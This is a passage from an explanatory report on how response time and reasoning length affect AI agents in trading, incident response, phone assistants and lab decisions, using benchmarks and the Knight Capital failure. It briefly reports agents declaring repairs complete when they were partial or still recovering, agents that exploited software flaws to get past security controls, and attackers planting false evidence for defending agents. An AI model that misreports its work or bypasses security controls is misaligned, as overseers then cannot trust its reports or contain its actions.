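Every version of the smaller model was faster than the best agent and lost money. Speed may not help a model that is often wrong. Suppose a correct trade earns $1 if made immediately, with the profit falling steadily to zero at two seconds, and a wrong trade always loses $1. A model that is right 80% of the time and takes 0.8 seconds earns an average of 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2, or 28 cents per trade. One that is right 55% of the time and takes 0.4 seconds loses about 1 cent per trade. Even with no delay, the less accurate model would earn only 10 cents.

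### The same trade-off in Street Fighter

Kang and colleagues also had the models play *Street Fighter*, a fighting game in which the opponent keeps moving while a model computes. They rated the models based on 40 matches between each pair.

| Parameters | Average bits | Response time | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6.8 (FPX) | 195 ms | 5.99 |
| 7 billion | 7.2 (FPX) | 354 ms | 2.33 |
| 3 billion | 8 | 222 ms | 2.19 |
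| 3 billion | 16 | 349 ms | 0.25 |
| 7 billion | 8 | 394 ms | −0.44 |
| 1.5 billion | 8 | 142 ms | −1.25 |

Speed mattered more in the game than in trading. The best player was a 3-billion-parameter model, and no 14-billion-parameter model was among the top six. Kang and colleagues explain that the game needs little strategy, so a small model with good instructions can choose useful moves.

Answering in less than about 200 milliseconds gains nothing, because each move takes that long to play out. The 1.5-billion-parameter model answered in 142 milliseconds, but its moves were too poor to win. Lowering precision also helped only up to a point. Against the 16-bit version of itself, the 3-billion-parameter model won 80% of matches with 30% of its layers at 4 bits, but only 12.5% when 60% of its layers were at 4 bits. The fully 8-bit version won 72.5%, three matches fewer than the best setting,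 a difference too small to rule out luck.

### What HFTBench can show about real trading

The cost of delay in HFTBench comes mainly from a penalty rule in the simulator. The historical price data have one value per second, but the response times of the two best agents differ by less than a tenth of a second, so the data can't show what that difference would have cost. The advantage of a faster model therefore depends largely on how steeply the simulator penalises delay.

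Results from other trading simulators also depend on such choices. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) compared twelve trading policies on the same artificial price histories under six sets of assumptions about when and how orders go through. As the title indicates, the assumptions affected how the policies ranked. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) surveyed 80 systems tested in real or simulated trading and found that only 47 came with a description of how their orders were carried out.

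The best setting in HFTBench is also uncertain. Kang and colleagues chose it by comparing results on the same day's data, which favours settings that did well that day by chance. The smaller model's results look noisy too. Its FPX version was only 8 milliseconds faster than its 8-bit version and used less precise arithmetic, yet it lost 5.7 percentage points less.

Despite HFTBench's name, no language model could compete in real high-frequency trading at these speeds. In the most common kind of race in London, the winner beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The broadest definition of a race that Aquilina and colleagues used covered only 3 milliseconds, while the best agent in HFTBench took 713 milliseconds. The benchmark's results are more relevant to trading opportunities that last for seconds, if such opportunities exist and faster programs have not already taken them.

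The 2% threshold raises a similar doubt. In the London data, the effective spread, a measure of the gap between buying and selling prices, averaged just over 0.03%. Those data come from a different market and year, but they suggest that gaps as wide as 2% are rare in heavily traded shares.

Yield also doesn't measure safety. An agent could earn 26.5% in a day by staking all its money on every trade, and lose most of it the same way the next day. To judge the risk, a developer would need to know how much the agent staked and the largest fall in its holdings. HFTBench also doesn't test longer reasoning. Its slower models do more computation for each word, or the same computation more precisely, so the results show the effect of delay but not the value of thinking mode.

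### Longer reasoning in slower markets

Cheng, Granger and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Not Algorithms*, varied both how long the models reasoned and how fast a simulated market moved. Their agents received tenders, which are offers to trade a block of assets at a set price before a deadline. After accepting a tender, an agent had to unwind the position by trading its way back out.

Longer reasoning helped the agents choose better tenders. But they also tried to accept tenders that had already expired, and they were left with assets they had not sold in time. Whether the extra reasoning was worthwhile depended on how fast the market moved.

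Cheng and colleagues reduced the losses from slow decisions by dividing the work. The model judged the tenders, using calculations prepared in advance, and an ordinary program handled the selling. This made the agent competitive with a program that followed fixed rules throughout, so the result is not evidence that the language model was better than conventional software. Waymo divides the work in its cars in a similar way.

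When an agent trades once a day, a few minutes of thinking do little harm, so longer reasoning should have its best chance to help. Chen and Wang (2026) tested this in *The Price of Thought* with models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google. On each of 241 trading days in 2024, a model ranked 100 US shares using price data or news. A simulated portfolio bought the top ten, bet against the bottom ten and held each position for five days. Chen and Wang compared low reasoning effort with none, or with the minimum setting for Google's model, and kept everything else the same.

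None of the nine full-year comparisons showed a reliable gain after trading costs. The study could easily have missed a small benefit, because the smallest average difference it could reliably detect was roughly 0.06 to 0.19 percentage points a day.

In one comparison, reasoning appeared to reduce returns. When Chen and Wang repeated the test three times on 48 of the dates, reasoning lowered the DeepSeek model's return on news with company names removed by about 0.09 percentage points a day, or about $9 on a $10,000 portfolio. But over the full year, the estimated effect for the same model and type of news was slightly positive. The repeated tests included nine such comparisons, so one could easily look harmful by chance. The simulation didn't model response time, so delay cannot explain the loss.

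*StockBench* (2025) also found that models trained for reasoning did not consistently beat ordinary versions over four months of trading. For the largest Qwen3 model, the reasoning version's worst fall from a peak was 14.9%, compared with 11.2% for the ordinary version.

A long enough delay can still matter in slower markets. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested agents on live market data and found that postponing their actions systematically reduced performance. But the test varied how often agents adjusted their portfolios, so it does not show that a few extra minutes of reasoning would also reduce performance.

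### When not trading is a safe fallback

If a trading agent misses a deadline, the simplest fallback is not to trade. An agent that holds no shares and has no open offers then loses only the profit it might have made. In HFTBench, the large model earned zero when low precision ruined its answers, probably because it no longer produced usable trades. That was better than every result for the smaller model, which kept trading and lost money.

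Suppose the $1 opportunity in the earlier calculation disappears after one second instead of two. The accurate model now loses an average of 4 cents per trade, and the less accurate one loses 12 cents. Both do best by not trading, however good the slower model's analysis is.

Doing nothing is riskier if the agent already has something at stake.

| Situation when time runs out | Effect of doing nothing | A possible fallback |
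|---|---|---|
| No shares and no open offers | Misses a possible profit | Do nothing |
| An open offer to buy or sell | Others can still trade at the old price | Cancel the offer automatically after a set time |
| Shares whose price may fall | The agent bears any further loss | Let a separate program sell at a set loss |
| An order to complete by a deadline | Leaves more to trade in less time | Let a simple program trade in regular portions |

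An agent with $50,000 in a share that is falling by 1% a minute loses about $500 in the first minute it spends deciding whether to sell, and the loss grows as it keeps deliberating. More often the agent doesn't know which way the price will move next, so waiting adds risk without adding a predictable loss. If price changes are independent from one minute to the next, the typical movement grows with the square root of time, so waiting four times as long doubles it. Doing nothing is also unsafe if other software keeps sending orders, as in the Knight Capital failure described in the next section.

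An agent can reduce the risk on an order with a deadline by trading early. *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* (2026) tested models on large orders that they had to complete in smaller parts. Every model traded relatively more while plenty of time remained, leaving less to trade near the deadline.

Fallbacks for open positions work best outside the language model, because the model may still be reasoning when the price falls. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. Seven of the designs had public code, and none of it enforced limits on losses or position size independently of the model. Commercial systems may have such limits, but developers who copy the published designs would have to add them.

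Wang and Saxena also simulated many agents responding to a fall in the same way. With 400 agents that sold as prices dropped, a 9.2% crash grew to 17.3%. Automatic halts and strict loss limits outside the model removed this extra fall. But a halt can leave an individual agent holding shares that are still losing value.

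## Incident response: diagnosing a fault while it does damage

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its servers was running old software. The server sent unwanted orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes while Knight's staff looked for the cause. Knight used no AI agent, but the AI agents that companies now use to handle outages and break-ins have the same problem, because the damage continues while they diagnose the fault.

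### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the SMARS servers so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

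The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers, so the setting switched it back on at the server the technician missed. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, so when the function was switched back on, it sent orders without stopping.

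Knight had a chance to notice the fault before the market opened at 9:30 am, and so before any harm occurred. From about 8:01 am, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

In the next 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. The average loss was

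$460 million / 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute

or about $170,000 per second. The real loss did not grow this evenly, because it also depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the positions. But if it had, disconnecting SMARS after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

While the orders continued, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse, because those servers still contained Power Peg, and new customer orders now activated it there too. The case shows that a slow diagnosis and a hasty wrong fix can both be expensive, but the SEC does not say when staff removed the code or how much this added to the loss.

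Staff could have stopped the damage without understanding Power Peg. Senior employees saw large positions building up in one account when the market opened. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop trading. At their average rate of growth, the unwanted positions would have exceeded the limit in about a second. Knight also had no procedure for halting SMARS, and the SEC criticised it for giving its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

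### Contain first, diagnose second

Operations and security teams draw a simple rule from such events: containment comes first, and the search for the cause comes afterwards.

The rule still requires a responder to do enough analysis to know that something is doing damage and roughly where, but not why. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) lists the activities that follow a break-in as analysis, containment, eradication and recovery. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes incident response as starting once an organisation has confirmed the break-in.

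Undoing the latest change, a common first response to an outage, can help only if that change caused the fault. Knight's staff removed the new code without having diagnosed the problem, and the repair failed. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the orders whatever the cause.

The table compares common steps. The times are typical and vary between systems.

| Step | Time to take effect | Reversibility | Collateral damage |
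|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a service | Seconds to minutes | Usually easy, but restarting can take time and leave a backlog | All users lose the service |
| Switch off one feature | Seconds, if developers built a switch | Easy | Only users of that feature lose it |
| Undo an update | Minutes | Usually possible, unless the update changed stored data | Small if the update is the cause, but can spread the fault if it isn't |
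| Isolate a machine from the network | Seconds to minutes | Easy to reconnect | Everything that depends on the machine fails |
| Block an account | Seconds | Easy | One person is locked out, or every program that uses the account stops |

A reversible step, such as taking a shop's website offline, can still do permanent harm, because restarting the site doesn't bring back the customers who left while it was down. Containment can also be incomplete, since an intruder who has stolen two accounts can keep using one after the company blocks the other.

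### When to stop a service

Suppose an update makes an online shop charge some customers twice, which costs the shop $10,000 a minute in refunds and lost business. Closing the checkout takes one minute and then costs $2,000 a minute in lost sales. A full diagnosis takes 30 minutes. Undoing the update takes three minutes and has a 60% chance of solving the problem. If that fails, the damage gets 50% worse until the diagnosis is finished.

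| Response | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Diagnose while the shop stays open | $300,000 |
| Undo the update immediately, and diagnose if that fails | $210,000 |
| Close the checkout, then diagnose | $70,000 |
| Close the checkout, undo the update, and diagnose if that fails | $40,000 |

Closing the checkout is much better than either an immediate repair or a full diagnosis. An immediate repair would need a chance of success above 91% to beat closing the checkout and diagnosing. The last row shows that a quick repair is a good idea once the checkout is closed, because a wrong guess then does little harm. This assumes that staff can test the repair with a trial purchase before reopening.

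The decision to stop has to be quick as well. If an agent spends ten minutes considering whether to close the checkout and learns nothing about the cause, the loss in the third row rises from $70,000 to $170,000.

More generally, let h be the harm per minute from the fault, c the harm per minute from the stop, s the minutes needed to stop, and T the minutes needed for diagnosis. Stopping first is better than diagnosing first when

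h·s + c·T < h·T

If the stop is nearly instant, this means that stopping is better whenever it does less harm per minute than the fault.

Halting a faulty system sometimes does more harm than the fault. Suppose an ambulance service updates its dispatch software, and one call in 200 then shows the wrong address. Each error delays an ambulance by 20 minutes, or 0.1 minutes per call on average. If the service halts the software, dispatchers have to work on paper, which delays every ambulance by three minutes. The halt adds 30 times as much delay as the fault, however long the diagnosis takes. Long delays may be more dangerous per minute than short ones, but they would have to be 30 times as dangerous to justify the halt. It would be better to contain the fault by having dispatchers read each address back to the caller, which takes a few seconds. Waymo's stationary cars in San Francisco also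 showed that stopping can be harmful.

### How quickly AI agents repair outages

Three studies from 2026 tested AI agents on live copies of online applications with simulated users. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 problems, such as a wrong network setting or a failing disk. Each agent had to submit a diagnosis and then fix the problem within 30 minutes. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models on 20 repair tasks, with an hour per task. It then checked whether each repair held under continuing traffic and after a restart or a repeat of the event that triggered the fault.

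In *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), new faults kept arriving while the agent worked. About 60 faults appeared over an hour, and each lasted four to twelve minutes before the test software removed it. The agent ran every two minutes, for at most 110 seconds at a time.

| Study | What changed while the agent was thinking | Time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Traffic continued, and some runs added short unrelated disturbances | 6 to 22 minutes on average to fix a problem | 40% to 79% fixed |
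| Fu and colleagues | Traffic continued, and most faults developed gradually | Median of 3.3 minutes to the first correct action | 26% to 59%, depending on the model |
| Tian and colleagues | Traffic continued and new faults arrived, with about six active at once | Median of 7 to 13 minutes to repair, counting only successes | At most 2.4% repaired while active |

These success rates come from different tasks and models, so they do not measure the effect of time pressure alone. But an agent that needs at least seven minutes for a repair will be too late for many faults that last four to twelve minutes. Tian and colleagues describe one such case, in which Claude Code, a coding agent, identified the affected service but tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the system rejected. By the time it undid the faulty update, the fault had about two minutes left, which was too little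 time for the repair to take effect. In another run, an agent undid a similar update within about three minutes, and the service recovered.

The results from Clark and colleagues show how the cost of a failed repair affects the choice between a fast agent and a more reliable one. Without the added disturbances, OpenAI's Codex took an average of 6.3 minutes and fixed 63.7% of problems. Claude Code took 11.7 minutes and fixed 75.6%. Suppose that damage continues while the agent works, and that a person needs H more minutes to fix the problem if the agent fails. Codex then leads to less damage when

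6.3 + 0.363·H < 11.7 + 0.244·H

which means when H is less than about 46 minutes. If people take longer than that, the slower agent is better.

Agents often fixed problems they had misdiagnosed. They succeeded in 22% to 62% of runs when the diagnosis was wrong, compared with 68% to 89% when it was right. Some recognised a familiar symptom and applied a standard remedy, while others kept trying until the system recovered. This supports acting before the diagnosis is complete, although a correct diagnosis helped. The agents rarely acted early, and ran an average of about 19 to 28 commands to inspect the system before first attempting a fix.

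### More reasoning and further changes

Longer reasoning made little difference in the tests by Fu and colleagues. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the success rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, an increase that could be due to chance. The average cost of a run more than doubled.

The agents often made the right repair but still failed. In 55% of runs they carried out every step of the reference solution, but only 59% of those runs passed. Some agents declared success while the system was still recovering. Others undid their own work, for example by raising the number of database connections past its limit after setting it correctly. Agents that made no further changes after a complete fix passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for agents that kept making changes.

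A late repair also leaves more to clean up. In 507 of the 1,948 failed runs, the agent corrected the planted fault but left damage behind, such as duplicate records. None of the three studies scored agents on whether they contained the fault before diagnosing it.

Tian and colleagues came closest to measuring the harm that builds up while a fault continues. For each agent, they compared the number of failed or slow user requests with the number when nobody responded. Users were worse off than with no response in 7 of the 19 setups, including one that used fixed rules instead of a language model. The worst setup increased disruption by half, and the best reduced it by 23%. The best setup completed no repairs, so either its partial measures helped or the results vary a lot between runs. The test schedule was also far more intense than a normal hour of operations.

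### Containing an intruder early or late

An intruder can use a delay to move deeper into the network. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) simulated an attack that starts with a fraudulent e-mail and ends with an attempt to steal data. The defending agent had 15 steps to read logs, isolate machines, block web addresses and reset accounts while the attacker advanced. Each model played 40 episodes.

| Model | Average step of first containment | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment |
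|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.1 | 100% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 8.6 | 75% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 9.0 | 92.5% | 65% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 10.6 | 62.5% | 45% |

Much of the apparent reduction in mistakes from waiting comes from episodes in which the model did nothing. Sonnet 4.5 took no containment step in 37.5% of episodes. When it did act, it made at least one wrong containment in 72% of episodes (45/62.5). The other three models did so in 70% to 83% of the episodes in which they acted. Acting later was therefore only slightly more accurate, if at all, and gave the attacker more time.

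A quick check of the target might help more than a long investigation. With every model, the agent took about half or more of its containment steps without first looking up trusted evidence about the machine, account or address involved. Barnes points out that isolating the wrong server can take down a company's own services. An attacker can try to cause this by planting false evidence for the agent to find.

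Barnes measured time in steps, so longer reasoning within a step gave the attacker no extra time. The scoring also did not penalize failure to contain the attack, so it can't show whether early containment was worth the mistakes.

Studies of recovery after an intrusion have similar limits. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) reports a 23% shorter recovery time than leading general-purpose models, measured on incident datasets. The paper acknowledges that its time figures need to be more realistic and that the agent's planning can be slow on complex networks. The agent in *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* uses a digital twin, a working copy of the network, to ground its recovery plans. Its recovery rate was 18 to 31 percentage points higher than that of leading models. Testing on a copy takes time, so this approach fits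 best after the company has isolated the affected machines.

Wrongly dismissing an alert can delay a response longer than slow reasoning does, because nobody then investigates. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested language models that sort security alerts in a simulated company. A model took 0.9 to 6 seconds per alert and removed 90% of false alarms, but it also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks it saw. Canale then added a fixed rule that sent the most serious alerts straight to human analysts. In the first three simulations with this rule, it sent analysts 80% of detected attacks regardless of the model's decision, and the model dismissed none of the remaining 25. In three further simulations, the model dismissed four attacks.

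### Acting on old telemetry

*Telemetry* is the stream of measurements, logs and alerts that a system sends about its own condition. In *Why Batch Pipelines Break AI Agents*, Hasnie warns that many companies collect it in batches for reports and dashboards, so an agent may start diagnosing an outage from data that are already five minutes old. By the time it acts, traffic may have moved to other servers, and its repair could disrupt a part of the network that is now working.

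Two agents can also act on batches from different times and make conflicting changes. Hasnie recommends a continuous, shared stream of events in which each agent announces what it is about to do. She works for a company that sells network automation, and her examples are illustrations, not measurements.

Knight's main monitoring tool lagged when trading was heavy, so its reports were inaccurate on the morning of the failure. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had lost nearly $7.5 million when it kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday. Even after that, Knight had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

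Fresh telemetry can also mislead, because a system takes time to recover after a correct repair. In the successful case that Tian and colleagues describe, the service was healthy again about five minutes after the agent undid the update. An agent that checked after two minutes might have concluded that the repair had failed and changed something else. Before acting, an agent should therefore confirm that the fault is still present and that any earlier repair has had time to work.

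### Agents as first responders

The software engineer Boris Tane argues that AI agents should respond to incidents before people do. In his proposal, the agent investigates, fixes what it can and calls a person only for a new kind of problem, with the evidence already prepared. Tane has founded a company based on this idea. The case for this approach rests largely on speed, since an agent can start immediately, while an engineer may have to wake up and log in.

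Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, accepts that agents will fix many incidents, but he worries about complex ones in which an agent's attempted repairs make things worse before anyone is called. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent had changed, perhaps while it was still making changes. He also expects more capable agents to be harder to predict, citing the OpenAI agents that exploited unknown software flaws to get past security controls.

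Their disagreement depends largely on whether an agent knows when it has failed. The results from Fu and colleagues support Hochstein. On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the necessary repair in 595 runs, and declared the work complete in 549 of those. An agent that wrongly believes it has succeeded won't call anyone. But human responders can also make things worse, as Knight's staff did. Stratus, an agent that can undo a failed attempt before trying again, had the highest success rate in Clark and colleagues' tests, so being able to undo changes may reduce the risk.

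Companies can keep much of the speed by letting agents take reversible containment steps on their own while limiting how many repairs they may attempt. Engineers also need a way to suspend the agent's access when they take over. Calling a person when the agent contains the fault, instead of after several failed repairs, causes some unnecessary interruptions but saves time when the agent is stuck. In the online shop example, a call that comes 20 minutes late adds $200,000 to the loss if the checkout is still open, and $40,000 if the agent has already closed it.

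## Deadlines in assistants and automated laboratories: what late answers are worth

An answer that misses a deadline loses all its value at once, whereas the damage from an outage or a break-in grows with each minute of delay. An AI assistant faces deadlines when its user wants something done at a particular time, and an automated laboratory faces them when a chemical reaction has to stop on schedule. A model that is late half the time can lose far more than half its value if the late answers are the ones that matter most.

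### A simulated phone whose clock keeps running

In *ARE* (2025), Meta Superintelligence Labs introduced Gaia2, a set of tasks that test an AI assistant on a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including e-mail, a calendar, a shop and taxi booking. The phone's clock runs while the assistant generates its reply, so new messages can arrive before it finishes. The clock pauses only after the assistant has reported back and is waiting for the user.

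Gaia2 includes 160 Time tasks, each solvable within five minutes. In one, the assistant must message the colleagues the user is meeting today to ask who will order the cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. In other tasks, it must repeat an action at fixed intervals, such as deleting new e-mails every minute for four minutes. In some, it must act when an event occurs, such as buying running shoes as soon as the right size comes into stock.

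An action with a set time counts as successful if it happens no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late. When the user wants an immediate response to an event, the test sets the target time 2 seconds after the event, so the assistant has 27 seconds to act.

That is tighter than it sounds, because the assistant makes only one tool call per step and receives new notifications only at the start of a step. If the shoes come into stock just after a step begins, the assistant must finish that step before it learns about them, then take at least one more to buy them. A model that takes 14 seconds per step would already be too late.

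### How reasoning affected the Time scores

*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the research, compared models on several kinds of task. The table shows success rates for some of them. Execution tasks test whether the assistant can make a long series of changes correctly, such as updating the ages of many contacts.

| Model and reasoning level | Execution tasks | Time tasks |
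|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5, low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5, high | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 8.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking mode | 62.1% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 7.3% |

More reasoning made GPT-5 much better at Execution tasks and worse at Time tasks. At the highest reasoning level, it had the best overall score of any model tested, but it completed none of the Time tasks in three runs of each.

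Froger and colleagues then repeated the Time tasks in an "instant" setting, which removed the time the model spent generating its replies. GPT-5 at the highest level rose from 0% to 34.4%, overtaking Claude 4 Sonnet, which rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could therefore work out what to do in about a third of the tasks, but it was too slow to do it when generation time counted.

GPT-5 still failed about two-thirds of the tasks in the instant setting, so delay was not the only difficulty. Some tasks need several actions at almost the same moment, which an assistant making one tool call at a time cannot manage. Allowing several calls at once saved GPT-5 at the low level an average of 207 seconds on Time tasks but did not raise its success rate, which was 1.0%, compared with 2.3% before, a difference that could be due to chance.

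Thinking mode also didn't always make an assistant slower overall. Claude 4 Sonnet did about equally well on Time tasks with and without it. Across Gaia2, the thinking version wrote more at each step but needed fewer steps, which may explain why the extra writing didn't hurt its results on Time tasks.

These models date from 2025, and their response times depended partly on the servers they ran on, so the scores are weak evidence about today's assistants. The comparison between the two settings is more lasting evidence, because it used the same models and tasks and changed only whether generation took time. But Gaia2 scores each task only as a pass or a fail, so it doesn't measure how much the late actions would have been worth.

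### Accepting or rejecting a laboratory sample

Laboratories increasingly use language models to plan and run experiments, and some steps have strict time limits. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) cites one automated laboratory where a reaction had to stop after 35 seconds. The paper measures the value of late answers in simulated laboratory work.

In their simulation, a model reads one, three or five noisy measurements of a sample of optical fibre or quantum dots (tiny semiconductor particles), then decides whether to accept the sample. Accepting a good sample earns 1, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting earns 0, apart from a negligible penalty for removing the sample. If no valid answer arrives in time, the software rejects the sample.

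If p is the probability that the sample is good, accepting it is worth on average

p·1 + (1 − p)·(−1) = 2p − 1

so the best decision is to accept when p is above one half. Each simulated sample has one of 42 equally likely hidden states, and the researchers chose how much noise to add to the measurements. A short program can therefore calculate p exactly. This made it possible to score every decision without having to estimate the right answer, but it also means that nobody would need a language model for this task. The researchers used it to study the link between an answer's value and its arrival time, and they do not claim that a language model should replace the exact calculation.

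One fibre sample had a 99.98% chance of being good. Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model tested, rejected it in fast mode after 0.9 seconds. In thinking mode, the model correctly accepted it after 3.7 seconds, but the deadline was 2.1 seconds and the software had already rejected the sample.

An answer that agrees with the fallback adds nothing, however quickly it arrives, just as a computation has no value if it can't change the action. When the fallback is to reject, only an acceptance can change the outcome, so Barazandeh and colleagues scored each answer by its *gain over the fallback*, which is 2p − 1 for accepting and 0 for rejecting.

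### What thinking added, with and without a deadline

The first test measured *decision regret*, the average amount by which a model's choice is worth less than the best choice, without accounting for time. On 1,200 decisions, Haiku's regret was 0.268 in fast mode and 0.057 in thinking mode, about 79% lower.

About 70% of this improvement came from no longer asking to continue measuring or adjusting the sample when the model should have accepted it. The model often made this mistake in fast mode, although the schedule left no time to continue. The instructions gave the length of each step and the cutoff but did not state that the decision was final. Much of the benefit of thinking therefore came from working out that there was no time left, rather than from judging the sample better.

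The researchers detected no further drop in regret when the model thought for longer. At the low effort level, 99% of answers arrived within 8.6 seconds, compared with 14.2 seconds at the high level.

The next experiment used 600 new decisions, removed the option to continue, and added deadlines. With a 60-second deadline, thinking mode earned 0.123 more per decision than fast mode. With a 2.1-second deadline, the advantage fell to 0.005, because 98.8% of fast answers arrived in time but only 54.5% of thinking answers did.

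Those deadlines started when the software sent the request, but in a laboratory the deadline starts when the measurement becomes available. When Barazandeh and colleagues timed answers from that point, preparing and spacing out the requests added a median of 4.6 seconds. With a 2.1-second deadline, at least 96.5% of answers in each mode were then late, and thinking had no advantage. The spacing came from their own test software, but a developer who times only the model can miss a delay that is longer than the deadline.

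### Why two averages can mislead

A developer who predicts the value of thinking by multiplying the fraction of answers that arrive on time by the average gain per answer will get the wrong result if late and on-time answers differ in average gain.

Suppose a model's answers improve on the fallback by an average of 0.2, and half of them arrive in time. Multiplying these predicts a gain of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 per decision. That prediction is too high if the hardest cases take the longest and also benefit most from the model's answer. For example, on-time answers might gain 0.05, while late ones would have gained 0.35 if they had arrived in time, which still averages 0.2. Since late answers contribute nothing, the actual gain is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a quarter of the prediction.

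More generally, let t be the share of answers that arrive in time, and let v_on and v_late be the average gains of on-time and late answers. If every answer is valid, then

predicted gain = t·[t·v_on + (1 − t)·v_late]

delivered gain = t·v_on

and the difference between them is

B = t·(1 − t)·(v_late − v_on)

In the example, B = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075, which is the gap between 0.1 and 0.025. The error is zero when all or none of the answers arrive in time, and for a given difference in value, it is largest when half do. If the late answers are worth less than the on-time ones, B is negative and the prediction is too low.

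Measuring the two averages more precisely doesn't help, because neither shows which answers were late. The developer has to record each answer's value together with its arrival time.

### Late answers worth five times as much

To measure this error, Barazandeh and colleagues collected one fast answer and one thinking answer from Haiku for each of 1,200 new decisions, with 60 seconds allowed. They then worked out what the same answers would have delivered under shorter deadlines, so that only the deadline could change the result.

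With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, 45% of thinking answers were on time. Late answers gained an average of 0.251 over the fallback, about five times the 0.051 gained by those on time. The amount of reasoning behind each answer explains much of this difference.

| Thinking tokens used | Number of answers | Average gain | On time at 2.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 540 | 0.049 | 96.7% |
| 1 to 150 | 206 | 0.015 | 10.2% |
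| 151 to 400 | 306 | 0.278 | 0% |
| More than 400 | 148 | 0.526 | 0% |

In thinking mode, Haiku sets how much it reasons, and in 540 cases it didn't reason at all. Those answers made up 96% of the on-time ones and were worth about as much as fast mode's answers, which gained 0.050 on average. Thinking mode therefore worked much like fast mode at this deadline, except that it missed the deadline more than half the time.

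The late answers were also more likely to be acceptances, the only answers that could add value. In thinking mode, the median acceptance took 4.6 seconds and the median rejection took 2.0. Haiku accepted 231 samples, but only 45 of those acceptances arrived in time.

The researchers made predictions within groups that had the same kind of sample, number of measurements and collection batch, to avoid comparing very different decisions. They then averaged across the groups. The table shows the average gain per decision.

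| Deadline | Fast mode, delivered | Thinking, predicted from averages | Thinking, delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 seconds | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.023 |
| 4 seconds | 0.049 | 0.099 | 0.046 |
| 6 seconds | 0.050 | 0.140 | 0.123 |
| 10 seconds | 0.050 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

With a 2.1-second deadline, the separate averages predicted twice the gain over fast mode that thinking delivered. The overestimate was 0.0241 per decision (95% confidence interval 0.0165 to 0.0317), or the value of about 24 good samples over 1,000 decisions. The error was larger at four seconds, where the averages predicted that thinking would be worth twice as much as fast mode, but the two delivered about the same value. At ten seconds, nearly every answer arrived in time and the prediction was accurate.

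The study can't show that thinking longer caused the higher gains, because harder decisions may both take longer and offer more to gain. Late answers still gained more when the researchers compared only similarly close decisions. The cause doesn't matter for predicting delivered value, since the deadline discards the same answers either way.

Haiku was also not told that the real deadline might be two seconds. In a later test of Haiku's thinking mode and Claude Opus 5.5, stating the actual deadline changed the delivered gain by an estimated 0.02 at most, though the true change could be as large as about 0.05.

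### The repeat and a second model

Barazandeh and colleagues repeated the test with 300 new decisions. Late thinking answers were again worth more than on-time ones (0.206 compared with 0.066). The separate averages again overstated thinking's advantage, this time by 0.0191 per decision (confidence interval 0.0039 to 0.0341).

At the 2.1-second deadline, fast mode delivered 0.025 more per decision in the original test, but thinking delivered 0.025 more in the repeat. The repeat's smaller sample left too much uncertainty to tell which mode was better. The evidence that averages overstate thinking's value is therefore stronger than the evidence for using fast mode at this deadline.

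The effects of thinking were less clear for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a more expensive model. Its regret was 0.062 in fast mode and 0.047 with thinking, a difference that could be due to chance. Extending the deadline from 2.1 to 60 seconds increased thinking's advantage by 0.015, which could also be due to chance. Sonnet's fast mode was already nearly as good as Haiku's thinking mode, so thinking may have had little left to improve. Sonnet also answered faster than Haiku when thinking, with 87% of its answers arriving within 2.1 seconds. The study could have missed real effects of a few hundredths per decision, so it doesn't show that thinking made no difference.

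### Choosing a model for the deadline

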